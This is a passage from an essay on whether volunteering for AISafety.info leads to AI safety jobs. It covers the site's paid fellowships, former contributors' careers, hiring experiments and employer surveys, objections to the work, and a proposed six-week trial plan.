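### The paid fellowships

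In 2023, volunteering could lead directly to paid work. The first distillation fellowship offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, or about $14 an hour for a 40-hour week. People applied by writing or improving articles on the site until 6 March. AISafety.info looked for consistently good articles, helpful feedback to other writers, and wider contributions such as organizing group work sessions or showing other applicants how things worked.

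The first fellows answered questions readers had requested through the site's search box. In the fellows' first progress report, AISafety.info invited any question about AI safety, "no matter how basic or advanced".

The second fellowship was to run from 3 July to 2 October, with the same pay and at least five places. AISafety.info expected to allow part-time fellowships. It planned to choose fellows mainly on the articles they submitted to the June write-a-thon and the help they gave other participants. The application form asked people to rank those they would most like to work with. This was a good hiring test because potential colleagues saw applicants do a sample of the job.

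There is no sign that a paid step like this still exists. In October 2023, AISafety.info still told participants that they would apply to future fellowships on the basis of its hackathons, but it does not seem to have announced a third round. Its later funding appeal mentions only a skeleton crew, and the December 2025 copy of its volunteer page lists only unpaid options. A new volunteer should assume there is no paid position to work toward.

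### What former contributors did next

Mateusz Bagiński, the volunteer who moved the site's articles into Google Docs, now runs AFFINE, a training program for people who want to work on AI alignment. The program's funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), describes his path into the field. He had two degrees in cognitive science and had worked as a programmer at a startup. He then studied AI safety, helped build AISafety.info and took part in hackathons before settling on theoretical research. In 2024 he was a fellow at PIBBSS, an AI safety research program. AFFINE planned its first seminar for about 35 people in a Czech chateau in spring 2026, and Bagiński has since invited applications for another in Portugal in January 2027.

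The AFFINE team includes plex, who kept AISafety.info going in its early years. If Bagiński and plex met through AISafety.info, that contact may have helped Bagiński's career more than the programming did.

Markov Grey, who posts on LessWrong as markov, was a distillation fellow. In October 2023, the month the second fellowship was due to end, he began publishing *AI Safety 101*, a series of introductions written with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. He is also the first author of *AI Safety Atlas* (2024), a textbook written with Segerie and colleagues at the French Center for AI Safety. According to its funding proposal, more than 400 students had used the book within six months. Grey had explained dozens of concepts for AISafety.info, so his later work was very similar to his work as a fellow. But he had also worked in software and cybersecurity, and had written scripts for the YouTube channel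 Rational Animations.

These two examples don't show that volunteering launched either career. The two people are easy to find because they did well, and their biographies would be the same if 200 people had helped the site in 2023 and only these two had found work in AI safety. AISafety.info also chose Bagiński's story for a page that encourages people to volunteer. And someone who gives up several hours a week for a year is unusually motivated, and might well have found a way into the field without AISafety.info.

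A fairer test would follow all fellowship applicants and compare those who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Nobody seems to have done this.

### What employers respond to

Economists have studied volunteering in general by sending employers fictitious job applications that are alike except that some mention volunteer work. Baert and Vujić, in *Does it Pay to Care?*, sent 576 applications to 288 office and sales vacancies in Belgium. Applications that mentioned volunteering got a positive reply 22.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the others. The difference in interview invitations was smaller (11.1% against 8.3%) and could more easily be due to chance. Women got nearly all of the benefit. Applicants who listed two or three volunteer roles did no better than those who listed one, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference.

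For *Does volunteering increase employment opportunities?* (2020), Alfonso-Costillo, Morales-Sánchez and López-Pintado sent 2,000 CVs for sales jobs in the United States. Of the CVs that employers opened, 14.4% of those with volunteering led to a callback, compared with 10.1% of those without. The benefit was clear in retail and real estate. In technology, CVs with volunteering got fewer callbacks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

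The least encouraging result comes from France. For *Bénévolat et accès à l'emploi* (2014), Bougard, Brodaty and colleagues sent 7,553 applications for IT and banking jobs around Paris. Volunteers were about as likely to get an interview as other applicants, and where there was a difference, they did worse. All the French applicants were men, which fits the Belgian result, but the American applicant who benefited from volunteering was also a man.

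Volunteering may help people more when employers would otherwise overlook them. Baert and Vujić found in *Immigrant Volunteering* that Belgian employers invited native applicants to interviews more than twice as often as migrants when neither had volunteered. They found no such gap among volunteers.

These experiments are only a rough guide to AI safety jobs. The Belgian applicants had served meals, raised money for a cancer charity or looked after a sports club's equipment, none of which had much to do with the jobs they applied for. Someone who has worked on AISafety.info can link to relevant work, and an AI safety employer can judge its quality.

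80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports the views of 38 leaders of organizations working to make AGI go well. They said they want to see people's work, and strongly recommended publishing projects, posts and even comments. Asked about training, they most often named courses by BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough background for jobs outside technical research.

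Published work seems to count for less than a recommendation. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a mentorship program for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They relied mainly on having worked with the applicant or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Organizations have few senior people to supervise new staff, and a bad hire wastes their time. A volunteer who works on difficult drafts for months might get a useful recommendation from an editor, especially if the employer knows the editor. A few accepted suggestions won't give the editor much to say.

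BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* adds that hiring managers want people who can lead work independently and have a strong track record, which can be "a few impressive projects". Suggesting edits is poor evidence of this, because someone else chose the topic and makes the final decision. Taking an article from an outline to publication is better evidence.

Competition is also strong. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. For research jobs, a volunteer who has made a few edits will compete with people who have done months of supervised research.

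In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026) describes six months of trying to move into the field from web design. She ran user research for AISafety.com, led the redesign of its events page, rebuilt another group's website, took a short course and went to a conference. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract. Her account is useful because she wrote it before she knew how her attempt would turn out.

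People had repeatedly told Marais to write publicly, but she doubted this was a good use of most people's time. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed. He thought applicants should show that they have already done similar work well, and for most jobs that isn't writing. By that standard, articles for AISafety.info are most useful to people who want jobs in writing, editing or communications. A programmer should have code to show, and someone who wants to work in operations would do better to organize an event.

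The skills gained from volunteering can help an applicant even if listing it on a CV doesn't. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides*, someone who selects applicants for MATS says that a ten-hour work task is far more informative than a CV, and that many of the people they accept look mediocre on paper. Practice at understanding hard arguments and explaining them quickly could help with such a task.

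### Objections

The Atlas proposal argues that distillation, or explaining other people's ideas, is a neglected research role in its own right, though would-be researchers may disagree. Its reason is that without distillation, every newcomer has to spend hours piecing together the same ideas. This suggests that the work is valuable, but not that it trains people to make discoveries. The proposal also acknowledges that distillers have no clear career path.

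AFFINE's seminar is a better argument for explanation as training, since participants study a topic until they can teach it. But Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research, wrote in a comment on the proposal that students often read papers or study mathematics to avoid the harder job of working on a problem with no obvious next step. Writing explanations can also be a way to avoid that job. After each article, a volunteer who wants to do research could find a question the sources don't answer and spend a few hours trying to answer it.

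Language models draft explanations well enough that a polished article now gives employers weaker evidence of its author's ability than it did in 2023. Distillers use these tools too. Grey's team used AI to analyze hundreds of sources for its newer chapters, but in about early 2025 it still expected each section it upgraded to take at least 20 hours. The work may be faster now.

Checking is harder to hand over to AI than drafting. MATS Research's interviewees said junior engineers often accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would send back. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, while judgment became more valuable. Judgment probably matters in the same way for articles. A volunteer who finds and disproves a false claim in a fluent draft has better evidence of skill than one who submits the draft.

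Unpaid work also favors people who can afford it. Marais treated her paid work "like a side project" for six months. She had heard rumors of exploitation and worried about people who need to work for free to get a job and feel they should sacrifice for the cause. One commenter said her own mentor was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn money. Another asked why generalists had to do months of unpaid work to get a job if they were really in such demand.

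The small time commitment at AISafety.info only partly resolves this objection. Small edits take little time but are not very impressive, so people with months to spare still have an advantage. Volunteers can at least set a limit on their hours in advance and keep to it.

Volunteers could spend the same hours on a course or an independent project. BlueDot's AGI strategy course is free and takes 30 hours. BlueDot says employers see it as a strong signal of motivation. That claim is partly advertising, but the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours also recommended BlueDot's courses, while AISafety.info is not among the programs they named most often. Someone who mainly wants background knowledge, or a credential that employers recognize, should probably take the course. An independent project is better evidence that someone can work alone, although a beginner may struggle to get feedback on it.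 At AISafety.info, by contrast, people can find out whether they like explaining AI safety without waiting for a course to start or thinking of a project.

### An 18-hour trial

Three hours a week for six weeks is the same amount of time that each Norwegian student spent. Suppose someone is considering a job in AI safety communications and wants to know whether the work suits them. They could divide the time like this:

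| Week | Task | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a topic and explain it on one page from memory. Then read several articles about it and suggest one small change. | The page, and the mistakes in it |
| 2 | Suggest four more changes, with sources. | Time spent, and any replies from editors |
| 3 | Ask an editor which explanation the site needs, and outline it in a few paragraphs. | Claims that turned out to be wrong or hard to source |
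| 4 | Write a draft of about 600 words. | How hard it was to start, and to keep going |
| 5 | Ask a friend who is new to the subject to read the draft and explain it back. Revise it. | What the friend misunderstood |
| 6 | Rewrite the page from week 1 without notes. Finish the draft and decide whether to continue. | Differences between the two pages |

If no editor replies in week 3, the volunteer can choose a topic and publish the explanation on a blog.

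Comparing the two one-page explanations is a simple test of learning, which the Norwegian trial lacked. If the volunteer has learned, the second should have fewer mistakes and make clearer which points researchers disagree about. The test doesn't show whether a course would have taught them more.

It's best to decide what would count as a good result before starting, because people who have put in 18 hours tend to look for reasons to continue. The volunteer might decide to go on if they looked forward to most of the sessions, their friend could repeat the main argument correctly, and the second page was clearly better than the first. Repeatedly putting off the writing is a bad sign, even if the finished draft is good, since a communications job would involve much more writing. Someone who enjoyed the reading but not the writing could try a course or a small research project. Someone whose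 favorite part was talking to the friend might prefer to advise newcomers.

Editors' decisions are weaker evidence, because five suggestions are too few for the acceptance rate to mean much and silence may only mean that the editors are busy. The reasons editors give are more informative. If an editor rejects two changes as factually wrong, the volunteer needs to check sources more carefully, but if the editor had already planned the same changes, the volunteer's judgment was fine.

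Accepted changes blend into an article, so the volunteer should save the old wording, the new wording and any comments from the editor. If editors accepted three of the five suggestions, an application could describe the work like this:

> I volunteered as a contributor to AISafety.info for 18 hours over six weeks. I suggested five changes to articles about AI progress, and editors accepted three. I also posted a 600-word explanation on my blog of how researchers forecast AI progress. I used a language model to find sources and checked each one myself.

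Claiming authorship of an article after changing three sentences would be misleading, as would describing the trial as a fellowship. The volunteer should ask before naming an editor as a reference, and should name only an editor who has seen enough of their work to say something specific about it. In most applications, the 600-word explanation should be the first link, because an employer can read it in a few minutes without working out who wrote which sentence.
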